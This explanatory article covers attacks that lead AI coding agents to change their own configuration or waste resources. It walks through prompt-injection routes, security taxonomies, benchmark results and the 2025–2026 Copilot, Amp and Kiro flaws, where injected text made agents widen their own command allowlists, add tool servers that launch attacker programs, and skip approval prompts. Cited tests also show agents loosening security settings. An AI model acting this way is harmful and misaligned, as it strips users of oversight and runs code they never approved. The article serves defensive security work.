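# Self-modification and resource-exhaustion attacks on autonomous AI agents

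## How an agent acts, what it can change and what it spends

An AI agent is a language model that works towards a goal by repeatedly choosing tool calls and reading their results. A tool is a function the agent can call, such as a file editor, a browser, a remote service or a shell (the program that runs typed commands). People use agents to write software and handle their mail, and in both jobs the agent reads text from strangers, some of whom are hostile. An attacker may get the agent to change its own settings, memory or standing instructions, so that it behaves differently from then on. An attacker may also get it to waste computing power, money and tokens (the word fragments that providers count to bill for a model's input and output). Both attacks can succeed without a break-in because they use abilities the user deliberately gave the agent.

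Suppose a developer maintains a small invoicing program. Invoices from the last day of a month carry the wrong date, one of the program's tests fails, and the developer asks a coding agent to fix the bug. The developer wrote every file in the repository (the folder that holds the project and its history) except a note on date formats. A stranger submitted the note some months ago, and the developer skimmed and accepted it. The stranger had included a paragraph for coding agents near the end.

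### The agent loop

The model itself only turns text into more text. Ordinary software around it, called the runtime, assembles its input, executes its tool calls and enforces limits. (Anthropic's guide to its coding agent, *How Claude Code works*, calls this layer the "harness".) *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes what the runtime does in OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, and work on the invoicing bug would follow much the same steps.

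The runtime begins by assembling the context, which is the text the model receives on one call. Codex combines general instructions, a list of the available tools, a message about permissions, any guidance the user has stored, a note on the working directory and, at the end, the developer's request. Some of the tools belong to Codex. Others come from MCP servers, programs that offer tools to agents through the Model Context Protocol. *Beyond the Payload* (2026), a study of attacks through code repositories, reduces this first step to a formula, in which ⊕ joins pieces of text end to end:

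initial context = system prompt ⊕ skills and rules ⊕ user prompt

The developer typed only the last term.

The model then produces either a final message or a request for a tool call. Here it requests a run of the tests. The request is text in a fixed format that gives the name of a tool and its arguments. The runtime checks whether the call needs the developer's approval, executes it, appends the output to the context and sends the enlarged context back to the model. In Anthropic's example of a bug fix, the agent runs the tests, reads the error, searches for the relevant files, reads them, edits the code and runs the tests again. Here, a search for the word "date" turns up the stranger's note. The model requests the file, the runtime supplies it, and the note stays in the context for every later model call in the session unless the runtime condenses the history to save space.

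*RAISED* (2026), a paper on making agents robust to injected instructions, calls each tool result an observation. It defines the context at any turn as the system prompt, the list of tools, the user's request and the full record of earlier tool calls and observations. The model has no other information about the task, so anyone who can write into an observation can influence the next action. A long observation also adds tokens to every later model call. The loop ends when the model produces a message for the user instead of another tool call, and Bolin points out that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before that happens. Unless the runtime imposes a limit, the model decides when to stop, and injected text can influence that decision.

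### Why the model may obey the stranger

If the paragraph in the note asks for something the developer never wanted and the model complies, the stranger has carried out a prompt injection, an attack in which a model follows text from an untrusted source as if it were an instruction from its user. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, contrasts this with SQL injection, an older attack in which someone types database commands into a field meant for data, such as the name box of a web form. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by passing the field's contents to the database separately from the command, so that the database engine never interprets them as a command. A language model has no separate channel for data. It receives one sequence of tokens and predicts the next, and nothing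 in that operation marks the developer's request as an instruction and the stranger's paragraph as data.

Developers label the items in a model's context. Codex gives each item a role, and system messages carry more weight than developer messages, which carry more than user messages. *Meta-SecAlign* (2025), which trains a model to resist injection, puts untrusted data in its own message type. A label works only if the model has learned to act on it, so *Meta-SecAlign* fine-tunes the model after adding the new type. This training changes how often the model obeys instructions in untrusted data, but it doesn't guarantee that the model will resist any given attack. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) lists separating instructions from data as an open research problem and calls most current approaches best-effort heuristics.

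Training an agent to ignore every instruction outside the user's message would also be a mistake. A web page may legitimately ask a visitor to enter a code from an email. The invoicing repository may contain a guide that asks contributors to run a formatting program, and the developer wants the agent to comply. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026), in *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, base an informal impossibility argument on such cases. In their example, an email requests a travel refund and says that the head of department has approved it. Whether the agent should act depends on whether the approval is real. An attacker can always claim that circumstances make an action appropriate, and a defender who rejects all such claims will also reject the true ones.

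To test this, they wrote 4,200 pairs of emails. The emails in each pair differed in a single clause, which in one version claimed an authority the user had not granted. Two of Meta's injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The detectors saw only the email, not the user's request, so the result is evidence against filters that inspect incoming text in isolation. The impossibility argument assumes that the agent cannot verify what it reads. An agent that could look up the approval in a system the attacker cannot reach would avoid that half of the dilemma.

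Models have become much harder to fool with prompt injection. The security firm Gray Swan runs a benchmark that gives an attacker up to 15 attempts per scenario. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reports a success rate of 2.0% against Claude Opus 5, down from 5.5% for Opus 4.8. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) gives 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. The figures from the two sources cannot be combined into one ranking, because Schneier on Security puts GPT-5.6 Sol at 20.0%, which suggests that the attack sets differed. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that Anthropic's tests in its own browser software recorded no successful attack on Opus 5 in 129 scenarios.

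Those are good numbers, but two things limit their use to a defender here. First, attackers can try repeatedly. A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, but the success rate within fifteen attempts was 20.0%, and a stranger who leaves several notes in several repositories gets many attempts. Second, the harms OpenAI lists for its Gray Swan test are data theft, data destruction, system compromise and unauthorized financial transactions, and the list doesn't include wasted resources. A model that has learned to refuse to send out passwords may not refuse to run a pointless search, because the search looks harmless each time.

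### How the attacker's text arrives

An attacker has four main routes into the context: the user's message, a web page or document, a tool result, and an installed skill.

An attacker can reach an agent directly through the user's message. This is a small risk for the invoicing developer, who has no reason to attack their own agent, although developers do paste in text that other people wrote. The risk is much greater for a company with an agent on its public website, where any visitor can write the messages and the company pays for the answers. *Commercial LLM Agents Are Already Vulnerable to Simple Yet Dangerous Attacks* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes this malicious user from the external attacker, who manipulates what the agent reads without ever messaging it. External attacks currently succeed more often, at least against one family of models. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6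 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that in OpenAI's tests, the models had low failure rates against direct injection and higher ones against attacks through tools and external content.

The web pages and documents an agent reads include the files in a repository. *Authority Is Not a String* (2026), which proposes a safer runtime for coding agents, lists the places where a contributor could leave an instruction: the README, AGENTS.md, skill files and source code comments. The agent opens a README when it has a reason to, but the runtime loads AGENTS.md automatically, before the model takes its first step. *RAISED* assumes that observations are the only part of the context that comes from outside the trust boundary, which is false in a repository where a stranger can edit AGENTS.md.

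The apparent source of a text can matter as much as its wording. Li and colleagues built a fake shop and wrote Reddit posts that pointed web agents to it. Agents that arrived through Reddit gave up private data such as credit card numbers in 10 out of 10 trials. When the researchers gave agents the shop's address directly, the attack failed all 10 times. Ten trials with agents from early 2025 are weak evidence of today's rates. The contrast still suggests that agents may be vulnerable to malicious text in repositories, since a developer's own project is among the most trusted places an agent visits.

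The third route, the tool result, is anything a tool returns, including error messages. A tool that was trustworthy when the developer connected it can change later. Bolin notes that an MCP server may revise its list of tools during a session.

A skill is a stored package of instructions, sometimes with code, that the agent loads for a kind of task. Someone who installs a skill wants the agent to obey it, so an attacker who writes or tampers with a popular skill does not need to disguise instructions as data.

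### What the agent can write and later obey

A successful injection ordinarily lasts only one session. Anthropic says each new Claude Code session starts with a fresh context, without the earlier conversation, so the stranger's paragraph disappears when the developer closes the session. An attack has persistence, meaning an effect that survives the session in which it arrived, only if something ends up in one of four kinds of storage that a later session reads.

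The runtime reads its configuration to decide which tools exist and which actions need approval. A developer can, for instance, list commands that the agent may run without asking. Memory consists of notes that the agent saves for itself, such as the developer's preferences, and Claude Code loads the first part of them at the start of every session. Standing instructions are files of guidance that enter the context in every session, such as AGENTS.md and Claude Code's counterpart, CLAUDE.md. *Security Impact of Coding Agent's Memory Files* (2026) points out that anyone who can modify such a file can pass instructions to the model without having any part in the developer's request. For skills, Claude Code shows the model their descriptions at the start of a session and loads a skill's full text when it is used.

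An agent's runtime is conventional software, so it applies a changed configuration setting every time, however cautious the model may be. A planted memory, instruction or skill instead reaches the model as text, which the model may still disregard, although the text now arrives as trusted guidance rather than as content from an unknown source.

A self-modification instruction is an attacker's instruction to change any of these things that govern the agent's later behaviour. Editing files is a coding agent's job, so an edit alone doesn't prove an attack. Correcting the date function changes the invoicing program, whereas adding a line to AGENTS.md because the stranger's note asked for it changes how the agent itself will behave. How easily the agent can make that second edit depends on the runtime. Claude Code has one mode that asks before each file edit and another that doesn't, and OpenClaw,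 a personal agent, can edit the workspace files that hold its own guidance.

### What the agent can consume

Every call to the model uses tokens for both the input context and the generated text. Tools use processor time, memory and disk space on the machine where they run. The runtime uses disk space too. Anthropic notes that Claude Code writes anything that passes through a tool to a transcript, so a huge command output takes up space even if nobody saves it. Some tools call services that charge by the request. Agents also take up people's attention. A developer has to read each approval request, and an agent with access to a mail account can bother everyone in the address book, as Li and colleagues showed when they got web agents to send phishing emails to a user's contacts.

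A resource-exhaustion instruction makes the agent consume far more of these things than its task needs. The term also covers a misleading tool result that contains no instruction. For example, if a service keeps reporting a temporary fault, an agent may reasonably keep retrying. Chen, Lyu and colleagues (2026) stress in *Bounded Autonomy*, a paper on defences against such attacks, that the attack can succeed even when the agent completes its task. The developer gets a correct invoice date and doesn't notice the problem until the bill arrives.

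The phrase "far more than its task needs" makes the definition hard to apply. Nobody knows in advance how many calls an obscure bug will require, and a long, expensive session may be legitimate. A self-modification instruction, by contrast, leaves a changed file that someone can find.

The two categories can overlap. A line in AGENTS.md that makes the agent run a needless search in every session is a self-modification that also consumes resources.

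### Chatbots, agents and accidents

A chatbot without tools can do little with the stranger's paragraph. It may say that it has changed its settings when it hasn't, or it may write an overlong answer. Anthropic makes the same distinction in its glossary, where a chat assistant returns text that the user must then apply. An agent can act on the same paragraph without the user, changing a file or incurring a charge on an account, and its final message to the developer might not mention either. According to David C, the potential damage is the worst an attacker could do with direct access to the agent's tools.

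These problems also occur without an attacker. According to Bolin, an early version of Codex listed its MCP tools in an inconsistent order and so lost the savings from reusing earlier computation. If a single file is so large that it fills the context again after every summary, Claude Code stops after a few attempts and shows an error, where it might otherwise loop. Agents also loosen controls by accident. OpenAI tested its models in simulated workplaces with ambiguous instructions and complicated permissions, and GPT-5.6 Sol had a security-weakening rate of 8.1%, while Astra's was zero. In a separate simulation of coding work inside the company, however, Astra sometimes gave automations broader permissions than the task required. OpenAI designed the workplace tests to provoke mistakes, so the rates overstate what ordinary users would see.

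Such an event is an attack if someone intends it. An oversized file or a confusing permission can also turn up by chance, though perhaps rarely. An attacker can choose the file that a coding agent is most likely to open, watch the result, and submit a better version later.

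## Where security taxonomies and benchmarks place the two attacks

Suppose the stranger's note gets the coding agent to add a line to AGENTS.md that triggers a needless search in every session. The security team at the developer's company has to file the incident under some heading. "Prompt injection" describes how the attack arrived, "persistence" describes what the attacker achieved, and "unbounded consumption" describes the damage. Each heading is correct and appears on at least one published list, but the advice and statistics a colleague finds will depend on which one they look up.

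### What each scheme sorts by

In August 2026 the OWASP GenAI Security Project, an open-source community that publishes security guidance, released a new edition of its best-known list, the Top 10 for LLM Applications (OWASP, 2026). SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications* reports that prompt injection ranks first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency. The other seven are supply chain risks, poisoned data and models, unbounded consumption, misinformation, exposure of hidden context, weaknesses in vectors and embeddings, and improper handling of the model's output. The AGENTS.md incident fits three of these categories, which differ in kind. Prompt injection is a method of attack, excessive agency is a design weakness in which a system has more tools, permissions or freedom than its job requires, and unbounded consumption is a form of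 damage.

OWASP also has a Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. Its headings include tool misuse, identity and privilege abuse, and memory and context poisoning, but none is specifically for resource consumption.

The American non-profit MITRE runs ATLAS, a catalogue of attacks on AI systems. In ATLAS, a tactic is an attacker's goal at one stage of an attack, and a technique is a way to achieve it. *ATLAS* (2026) defines three relevant tactics: persistence is keeping a foothold, privilege escalation is gaining higher-level permissions, and impact is disrupting or damaging systems and data. MITRE notes that techniques for privilege escalation often overlap with those for persistence.

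*Breaking Agent Backbones* (Bazinska, Mathys and colleagues, 2025) presents b3, a benchmark for the models inside agents. It classifies each attack by its route (direct or indirect) and by one of six objectives: stealing data, injecting content, manipulating the agent's decisions and behavior, causing denial of service, compromising systems and tools, or getting around content policies. In one example, an attacker poisons a coding assistant's rule file so that the assistant adds a malicious package to the code it writes. Under this classification, changing the assistant's standing instructions is the route and adding the package is the objective, although for the invoicing developer a change to standing instructions would be the main harm.

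*Towards Secure Agent Skills* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) classifies the threats from malicious skills in three layers: how a skill reaches the user and gains trust, what it does once active, and how its effects outlast the session or spread to other agents. The layers contain seven categories and 19 scenarios.

| Scheme | Sorts by | Resource exhaustion | Self-modification |
|---|---|---|---|
| OWASP LLM Top 10 (2026) | A mixture | Unbounded consumption | No heading; closest is excessive agency |
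| OWASP Agentic Top 10 (2025) | A mixture | No heading; closest is tool misuse | Memory and context poisoning, for part of it |
| MITRE ATLAS | Attacker's aim, then technique | Cost Harvesting | Several techniques, one of them for configuration |
| b3 | Route and objective | Denial-of-service | No heading; closest are behavior manipulation and system and tool compromise |
| Agent skills taxonomy | Stage of the attack | No heading | Persistence, which covers poisoned memory and configuration files |

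### Does each attack have its own entry?

The OWASP LLM list and b3 generally give resource exhaustion its own entry and spread self-modification across memory poisoning, persistence, privilege escalation and configuration changes. Resource exhaustion may be easier to separate because a huge bill is a distinctive kind of damage. The skills taxonomy, however, has a category for poisoned configuration but none for resource exhaustion.

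ATLAS has had a dedicated entry for changed configuration since October 2025, according to MITRE's *Updates* (2025). MITRE's *Modify AI Agent Configuration* covers changes to the system prompt, knowledge sources and tool settings, including the removal of a requirement for human approval. Such changes outlast a single agent and affect every agent that shares the configuration. The entry is wider than self-modification because it includes an intruder who edits the settings file in a text editor, even if the agent did nothing. It is also narrower because it excludes planted memories, which belong to a separate technique described in MITRE's *AI Agent Context Poisoning*, and tampered skills, which fall under a third, AI Agent Tool Poisoning.

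In May 2026, PromptRiskDB, a website that republishes ATLAS entries, listed the configuration technique under the persistence and defense evasion tactics but not under privilege escalation. An agent that stops asking for approval has arguably gained a permission, so a defender who searches ATLAS only for privilege escalation could miss the entry. The ATLAS-based threat model for OpenClaw, the personal agent, also places configuration tampering under persistence, along with malicious skills.

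Resource exhaustion is also scattered across several categories. MITRE's *Cost Harvesting* covers attempts to raise a victim's costs through large numbers of simple queries, small numbers of demanding ones, or attacks on agents. The agent variant, *Agentic Resource Consumption*, uses injected text or poisoned data to push an agent into needless tool calls or loops where it keeps delegating work to itself. Wasting the time of people who review an agent's actions falls under a different technique, *Spamming AI System with Chaff Data*. A tool that returns invented errors to influence an agent falls under tool poisoning.

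Palo Alto Networks' *Potential denial of wallet abusing AI services* documents a commercial alert for a sudden spike in requests to a model. (Denial of wallet is an attack that harms the victim by running up a usage-based bill.) The company maps the spike to two ATLAS techniques, one OWASP number, and two techniques in ATT&CK, MITRE's catalogue of conventional computer attacks. One of the ATT&CK labels is Resource Hijacking, in which attackers use the victim's resources for their own purposes. MITRE distinguishes cost harvesting from hijacking, but a spike in requests looks the same whatever the attacker's motive, so the alert has to carry both labels. The OWASP number is LLM10, which meant unbounded consumption in the 2025 edition. In the order SC Media gives for 2026, unbounded consumption is sixth and improper output handling is tenth, so incidents from the two years can't be compared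 by number alone.

### What a heading adds and what it hides

When a taxonomy lists an attack under its own heading, an organization can make someone responsible for it and count cases of it. A team that works through "unbounded consumption" has to ask who can spend the company's money and what limits the spending. It might never ask those questions if it considered only "prompt injection." Similarly, an entry for changed configuration points the team to a file that someone can protect and compare with an earlier version.

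ATLAS also grades the evidence behind each entry. MITRE calls a technique feasible if it has worked in research, demonstrated if it has worked in an exercise on a realistic system, and realized if an attacker has used it in a real incident. PromptRiskDB's copy of ATLAS grades the configuration technique as demonstrated. Another copy, insidejob's *Cost Harvesting*, graded cost harvesting only as feasible in April 2026. This difference is weak evidence that cost attacks are rarer, because someone has to notice and report an attack before it can count as realized, and a company may well mistake an inflated bill for ordinary use.

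Separate headings hide the two attacks' common cause. If the company files the AGENTS.md incident under consumption, it will probably set a spending limit. The limit caps the bill, but the line stays in the file, and the attacker's next line may make the agent do something other than search. If the company files the incident as a configuration change and deletes the line, the stranger's note is still in the repository, and the agent may add the line again.

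Excessive agency comes closer to describing what the two attacks share, since both need an agent that can do more than its job requires. It is now third in OWASP's 2026 ranking, which OWASP tested against thousands of real incidents. Michael Bargury of the security company Zenity says that expert judgment and the incident record agree most clearly on this risk. He is not neutral, since Zenity sells protection for agents and he was speaking in OWASP's own announcement, but his advice to limit what a fooled agent can reach applies to both attacks.

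An attack can also have its own category without having a listed countermeasure. MITRE's D3FEND, a catalogue of defences, links attack techniques to countermeasures through the files, processes and other objects that both involve. It doesn't yet list any such objects for Modify AI Agent Configuration or Agentic Resource Consumption.

### How much research each attack receives

*Talk is (Not) Cheap* (Iyer, Jamshidi and colleagues, 2026) used a language model to extract attacks from 932 papers published since 2023. Jailbreaking, or getting a model to produce what its developer trained it to refuse, had 2,869 mentions in 712 papers. Prompt injection had 472 mentions in 192 papers. Service disruption, the paper's category for attacks on availability, had 134 mentions in 49 papers, about 5% of those surveyed.

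Even that figure overstates the work on agents. When Iyer and colleagues sorted their 507 attack types by target and technique, 27 aimed at service disruption, and only four of those worked through text planted in outside data, for instance by triggering resource-intensive tool calls. The papers come from a database without published inclusion criteria, and in a spot check the extraction missed about one attack in ten, mostly lesser-known ones, so small categories may be somewhat larger than they appear. Errors of that size couldn't explain a 21-to-1 ratio, however.

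No comparable number exists for self-modification, because the audit has no such category. Under its rule, attacks that require the model to act, not merely to write something harmful, count as "System & Tool Hijacking". An attack that alters a settings file would presumably go in that category, along with every other misuse of a tool.

The audit also checked six public benchmarks and found that none tested service disruption. The three main ones covered at most six of the grid's 24 cells. This is a gap in widely used tests, but some newer benchmarks do cover the subject. b3 has a denial-of-service objective, and a benchmark from April 2026 has a resource-exhaustion category.

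### AgentHazard's results

*AgentHazard* (Feng, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether agents notice harm that builds up over several innocent-looking steps. Each case gives the agent an ordinary job, such as debugging, a file with gaps in it and a check the result must pass. The agent can fill the gaps and pass the check only by doing something harmful. The researchers generated more than 8,000 candidates, ran them in isolated environments, discarded the ones that didn't work and had language models and people review the rest. The final 2,653 cases combine ten kinds of harm with ten ways of introducing or disguising it.

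They define resource exhaustion as intentional abuse of computation, storage, API quotas (limits on calls to a service) or execution loops to degrade performance, raise costs or deny service. Self-modification has no category of its own. The nearest are persistence, which covers methods such as backdoors and scheduled jobs, and privilege escalation, which covers attempts to escape containment or gain elevated privileges. Both definitions cover the computer but not the agent's own memory and standing instructions.

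The researchers tested mostly open models in three runtimes: Claude Code, OpenClaw and IFlow. Another language model read the record of each run, decided whether it was harmful and gave it a severity score from 0 to 10. The attack success rate is the share of runs it judged harmful. These are the rates, in percent, for two of the models:

| Model and runtime | Resource exhaustion | Persistence | Privilege escalation | All ten categories |
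|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K2, Claude Code | 21.0 | 30.3 | 28.9 | 24.6 |
| Kimi-K2, OpenClaw | 65.0 | 68.7 | 67.0 | 71.1 |
| Kimi-K2, IFlow | 97.0 | 89.9 | 83.5 | 90.0 |
| GLM-4.6, Claude Code | 87.0 | 89.9 | 77.3 | 82.9 |
| GLM-4.6, OpenClaw | 81.0 | 81.8 | 53.6 | 70.8 |
| GLM-4.6, IFlow | 95.0 | 89.9 | 83.5 | 89.0 |

Across AgentHazard's 21 combinations of model and runtime, the success rate for resource exhaustion exceeds the combination's overall rate in 16, and the rate for persistence does so in 19, so Feng and colleagues' claim that both "consistently" yield higher success rates is a little too strong. They suggest, plausibly, that routine operations can achieve both harms without setting off strong safety signals. Privilege escalation falls below the overall rate in 15 combinations. Anyone using AgentHazard as indirect evidence about self-modification will therefore reach opposite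 conclusions depending on which neighbouring category they choose.

The runtime affects the success rate far more than the category does. Resource-exhaustion cases succeeded 21% of the time against Kimi-K2 in Claude Code and 97% of the time against the same model in IFlow, a much larger difference than any between categories in the table.

These rates do not predict how often the stranger's note would work, because in most AgentHazard cases the harmful task reaches the agent in some other way. The strategy most like the note, hiding follow-up instructions in logs, documentation or README files, was the least effective of the ten in both Claude Code and OpenClaw.

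### Why a single success rate misleads

An evaluator can check whether an attack changed a setting by inspecting the file, then start a new session to see whether the agent skips an approval it used to request. The new session matters more for a planted memory or instruction, which the model may disregard. Both checks give yes-or-no results, so two rates would describe the outcome fairly well, one for changes written and one for changes that later affected behaviour.

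Consumption is a matter of degree, so a success rate requires a threshold, and the threshold requires a baseline. Suppose the coding agent fixes the invoicing bug three times without an attack and uses 30,000, 40,000 and 80,000 tokens. With the stranger's note present it uses 120,000. The amplification factor is consumption under attack divided by the baseline:

amplification factor = tokens used under attack ÷ baseline tokens

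The amplification is 4-fold against the cheapest clean run, 3-fold against the median, 2.4-fold against the mean and 1.5-fold against the most expensive run. If an evaluator counts any doubling as a success, the attack succeeds against every baseline except the most expensive run. In their abstract, Iyer and colleagues mention published attacks with 46-fold token amplification but give no baseline, so a defender can't estimate a bill from that number.

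A yes-or-no rate also counts small and ruinous waste the same. An attack that adds 10% to every session's resource use could score 100%, while one that usually fails but occasionally runs all weekend could score 5% and use far more resources. AgentHazard's severity scores don't solve this, because a model assigns them from a transcript without measuring tokens, processor time or money. b3 allows any score between 0 and 1, but Bazinska and colleagues test one model call at a time, and an agent loop may use up resources over hundreds of calls that each look reasonable.

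The test environment can affect both kinds of measurement. In AgentHazard, each OpenClaw case ran in a container with two processor cores, 4 GB of memory and no state carried over to another case. The hardware limited how much processing power and memory an attack could tie up. Because there was no later session, the test could not show whether a change meant to persist would have had any effect.

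## Changing the agent's permissions and tool settings

In the summer of 2025, security researchers found the same flaw in three coding agents: GitHub Copilot, Amp and AWS Kiro. Anyone who could get one of these agents to read their text could make it run a program on the developer's computer. The attacker needed only the agent's ordinary ability to edit files, because the agent could edit a file that determined what else it could do. The vendors released fixes within weeks, but in 2026 researchers carried out much the same attack on Kiro again.

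### How permission to edit becomes permission to run

The flaw exists when four things are true at once. In the invoicing repository, they would combine like this:

1. Untrusted text reaches the agent, in this case the paragraph in the stranger's note.
2. The agent may write files without approval. The developer has allowed this so that the agent can correct the date function without asking about every line.
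3. One of the files within reach is configuration, which decides what needs approval or which MCP servers start. The stranger's paragraph presents a change to this file as part of setting up the project, and the model makes the change.
4. The runtime reloads the file and applies the new configuration, whoever wrote it.

Now either the agent can run commands without asking, or a program the stranger chose is already running. The developer agreed to file edits and would have refused an unknown program, but through the settings file, permission to edit files became permission to run programs. The program has the developer's privileges, so it can read the source code and any passwords or cloud credentials that the developer can read.

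Each of these conditions has a sensible purpose. Teams keep settings in files so that everyone on a project has the same ones, and automatic reloading saves a restart. A vendor can stop the attack by removing any one of the four conditions. No vendor can promise to keep hostile text out of the context or to make the model ignore it, so the remaining options are to block the agent's write to the settings, store the settings elsewhere or disable automatic reloading.

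### Widening the list of permitted commands

The security researcher Johann Rehberger noticed that Copilot's agent mode in VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, created and changed project files on disk without letting the user review the changes first. *GitHub Copilot*, a post on his blog Embrace The Red, describes how he then looked for a security setting stored in the project folder and found one that turned off every confirmation, including those for shell commands. The setting was experimental but came with the standard edition of the editor.

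In his demonstration, Rehberger put the injected instruction in a source file comment and asked Copilot about the file. Copilot changed the setting, immediately stopped asking for approval, and ran a command that opened the calculator, a common, harmless way to show that an attacker can run programs. Hiding the instruction in invisible characters also worked, but much less reliably.

Amp, a coding agent from Sourcegraph, had a narrower setting, a list of commands the agent could run without asking. Embrace The Red's *Amp Code* reports that the agent could add entries to its own list. Kiro, a code editor with a built-in agent from Amazon Web Services (AWS), had a similar list in the project folder. Rehberger tested Kiro on the day of its release, and Embrace The Red's *AWS Kiro* describes how an injected instruction extended the list to cover every command.

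To get a command run this way, the attacker needs the model to obey twice, first by widening the list and then by running the command, and it could refuse either time. But the changed setting stays in the file. If the invoicing agent widened its list and then refused the stranger's command, the developer would still have lost the approval step, including for the agent's own mistakes, until someone noticed the change.

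### Registering a new tool server

The other variant adds an MCP server. If the server runs on the developer's machine, its configuration entry includes the command that starts it, so whoever writes the entry chooses a program for the runtime to start.

Amp and Kiro both let the agent add a new server. Amp launched the server as soon as the agent had added it, and Kiro launched it when the settings file was saved. Kiro kept its permitted commands in a separate file. In both cases, Rehberger's "server" was a few lines of code that opened the calculator.

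This attack requires the model to comply only once. The runtime then starts the program without another decision by the model, so the model can't refuse to run a suspicious command. Asking the developer to approve each tool call doesn't help either, because the program runs before any tool call. A vendor that fixed only the list of permitted commands would leave the more direct attack open.

Copilot may have been vulnerable to this variant too. When Microsoft asked for more information, Rehberger pointed to other files that the agent could write, including those for MCP servers and automated tasks. He also warned about projects where developers use several agents. The agents' settings are often in the same folder, so one agent could loosen the controls on another.

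### The repairs of 2025

Rehberger reported the Copilot flaw, catalogued as CVE-2025-53773, on 29 June 2025, and Microsoft released a fix on 12 August. Microsoft's *GitHub Copilot and Visual Studio Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (2025) rates its severity 7.8 out of 10 and credits two researchers besides Rehberger. That three people found it in one summer suggests it wasn't hard to spot. The advisory listed no known attacks and rated future ones as less likely than not. It names the repaired version of Visual Studio 2022 but doesn't explain the repair, so defenders can't tell from it whether Microsoft protected only the one setting or the whole class of files.

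Sourcegraph fixed Amp within days of hearing from Rehberger in July. Embrace The Red does not give a CVE number or describe the fix.

AWS's October bulletin, *Amazon Q Developer and Kiro* (2025), states that Kiro 0.1.42, released on 1 August, requires a person to confirm these actions "when configured in Supervised mode". In that mode the developer reviews the agent's changes, while in Kiro's other mode, Autopilot, the agent works without stopping. AWS acknowledged that the flaw had affected both modes, but the fix it described covered only Supervised mode.

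The bulletin also said that an attacker would need "local system access" to inject the instructions. Rehberger says on Embrace The Red that a remote attacker only needs to control data that Kiro processes, such as source code, an uploaded image or the result of a tool call. His account is more convincing, because the stranger in the invoicing example has no access to the developer's computer, and the note gets there because the developer accepted it.

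Rehberger had recommended that AWS require the developer's approval before Kiro writes files, and that it move sensitive options out of the project folder into the user's own profile. Moving the options isn't enough by itself. Amp already kept its settings in the user's profile, which would have protected them from an agent confined to the project folder, but Amp's agent could write outside that folder without asking.

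### Kiro again in 2026

*When the AI Edits Its Own Trust Boundary* (Fishbein, 2026) describes Fishbein's research with Eran Segal of Kodem Security on Kiro 0.9.2 and 0.10.16, both released after the first repair. The researchers built a web page that looked like ordinary technical documentation but contained instructions in text too small and pale for a person to see. Kiro asked permission to fetch the page, and the user agreed. Kiro then followed the hidden instructions and added an entry to its list of MCP servers without asking again. The runtime reloaded the list and started the program specified in the new entry, which sent the computer's name and the user's name to a server that the researchers controlled.

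Kiro sometimes warned that the configuration had changed and asked for approval, but it reloaded the file whatever the user answered, so the warning didn't stop the attack. The list was in the user's home folder, not in the project, which again shows that location alone doesn't protect a file.

The evidence is weaker on how easily an attacker could fool the model. Fishbein reports success within one or two attempts but doesn't give the total number of trials. In the published demonstration, the user also told Kiro to fetch the page "and follow the instructions", which makes the model much more likely to obey the page. Developers do make such requests when they install software, so the scenario is realistic, but it doesn't show that the attack would also work if the user only asked for a summary. The runtime has a defect in either case, because the agent could modify a file that controls which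 programs start.

The tests included Autopilot mode, which Fishbein describes as the default for trusted projects. AWS's bulletin had promised confirmation only in Supervised mode. A successful attack in Autopilot therefore more likely shows that the 2025 repair left a gap than that it broke, though the difference hardly matters to developers who kept the default.

A second report, AWS's *CVE-2026-10591* (2026), disclosed in June that crafted instructions could make Kiro's file-writing tool change files in ways that led to commands being run. The bulletin's example is the file of automated tasks, which could run when someone opened the folder. A year earlier, Rehberger had warned Microsoft that the same file was a danger in Copilot. AWS credits the security company Cymulate with the finding and lists 0.11 as the fixed version. Fishbein and Segal had reported their attack in February. AWS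 told them in April that it had deployed a fix, which they confirmed in version 0.11.130, but it chose not to issue a CVE number for their report. A company that tracks its exposure only by CVE number would therefore have missed both the flaw they reported and the original Kiro flaw, which has no CVE number either.

The current fix is broader. AWS's *Privacy and security*, a documentation page updated in August 2026, lists protected paths that the agent can't write to without explicit approval, in either mode. They include the editor's settings folder, the internal files of the version-control system Git, and the list of MCP servers. If the developer declines, the agent skips the write and continues the task.

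The developer has to approve a change to a settings file before the agent writes it. In Supervised mode, Kiro ordinarily writes changes to disk while the agent works and asks the developer to accept or reject them at the end of its turn. Rejecting them restores the old files. This is fine for the date function, but if the runtime has already reloaded a settings file and started a program, restoring the file doesn't undo what the program did.

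A list of protected paths works only for the files someone thought to include. AGENTS.md, for example, isn't on Kiro's list, although it can change the agent's behaviour in every later session. The protection also covers only the agent's file-editing tools. Shell commands follow a separate approval policy, so AWS advises developers to keep their list of trusted commands short.

Vendors could forbid agents from changing any settings, but users sometimes want them to. AWS's *Simplified Agent Creation, Granular Tool Trust and Session Settings* describes a compromise in Kiro's command-line version. The user can ask the agent to adjust settings for the current session, and Kiro keeps the changes in memory rather than in the configuration files and discards them when the session ends. An injected change of this kind would not persist, but the agent could still do damage before the session ended.

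AWS has since added a mode to Kiro that automatically approves routine actions, blocks risky ones and asks the user about unclear cases. This reduces interruptions, but somebody has to decide whether a change to a settings file should ever count as routine, and the history of these flaws suggests that it shouldn't.

### Settings that arrive with the repository

Instead of a note, the stranger could contribute a settings file. When the developer downloads the repository and starts the agent, the runtime reads the stranger's settings. At that point the agent hasn't written anything, and the model may not have read anything either.

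In *Caught in the Hook*, Donenfeld and Vanunu (2026) of the security company Check Point report three flaws of this kind that they found in Claude Code. Claude Code can read settings from a file in the repository so that a team can share them. Anyone who can commit changes to the repository can therefore change the settings for everyone who uses Claude Code in it.

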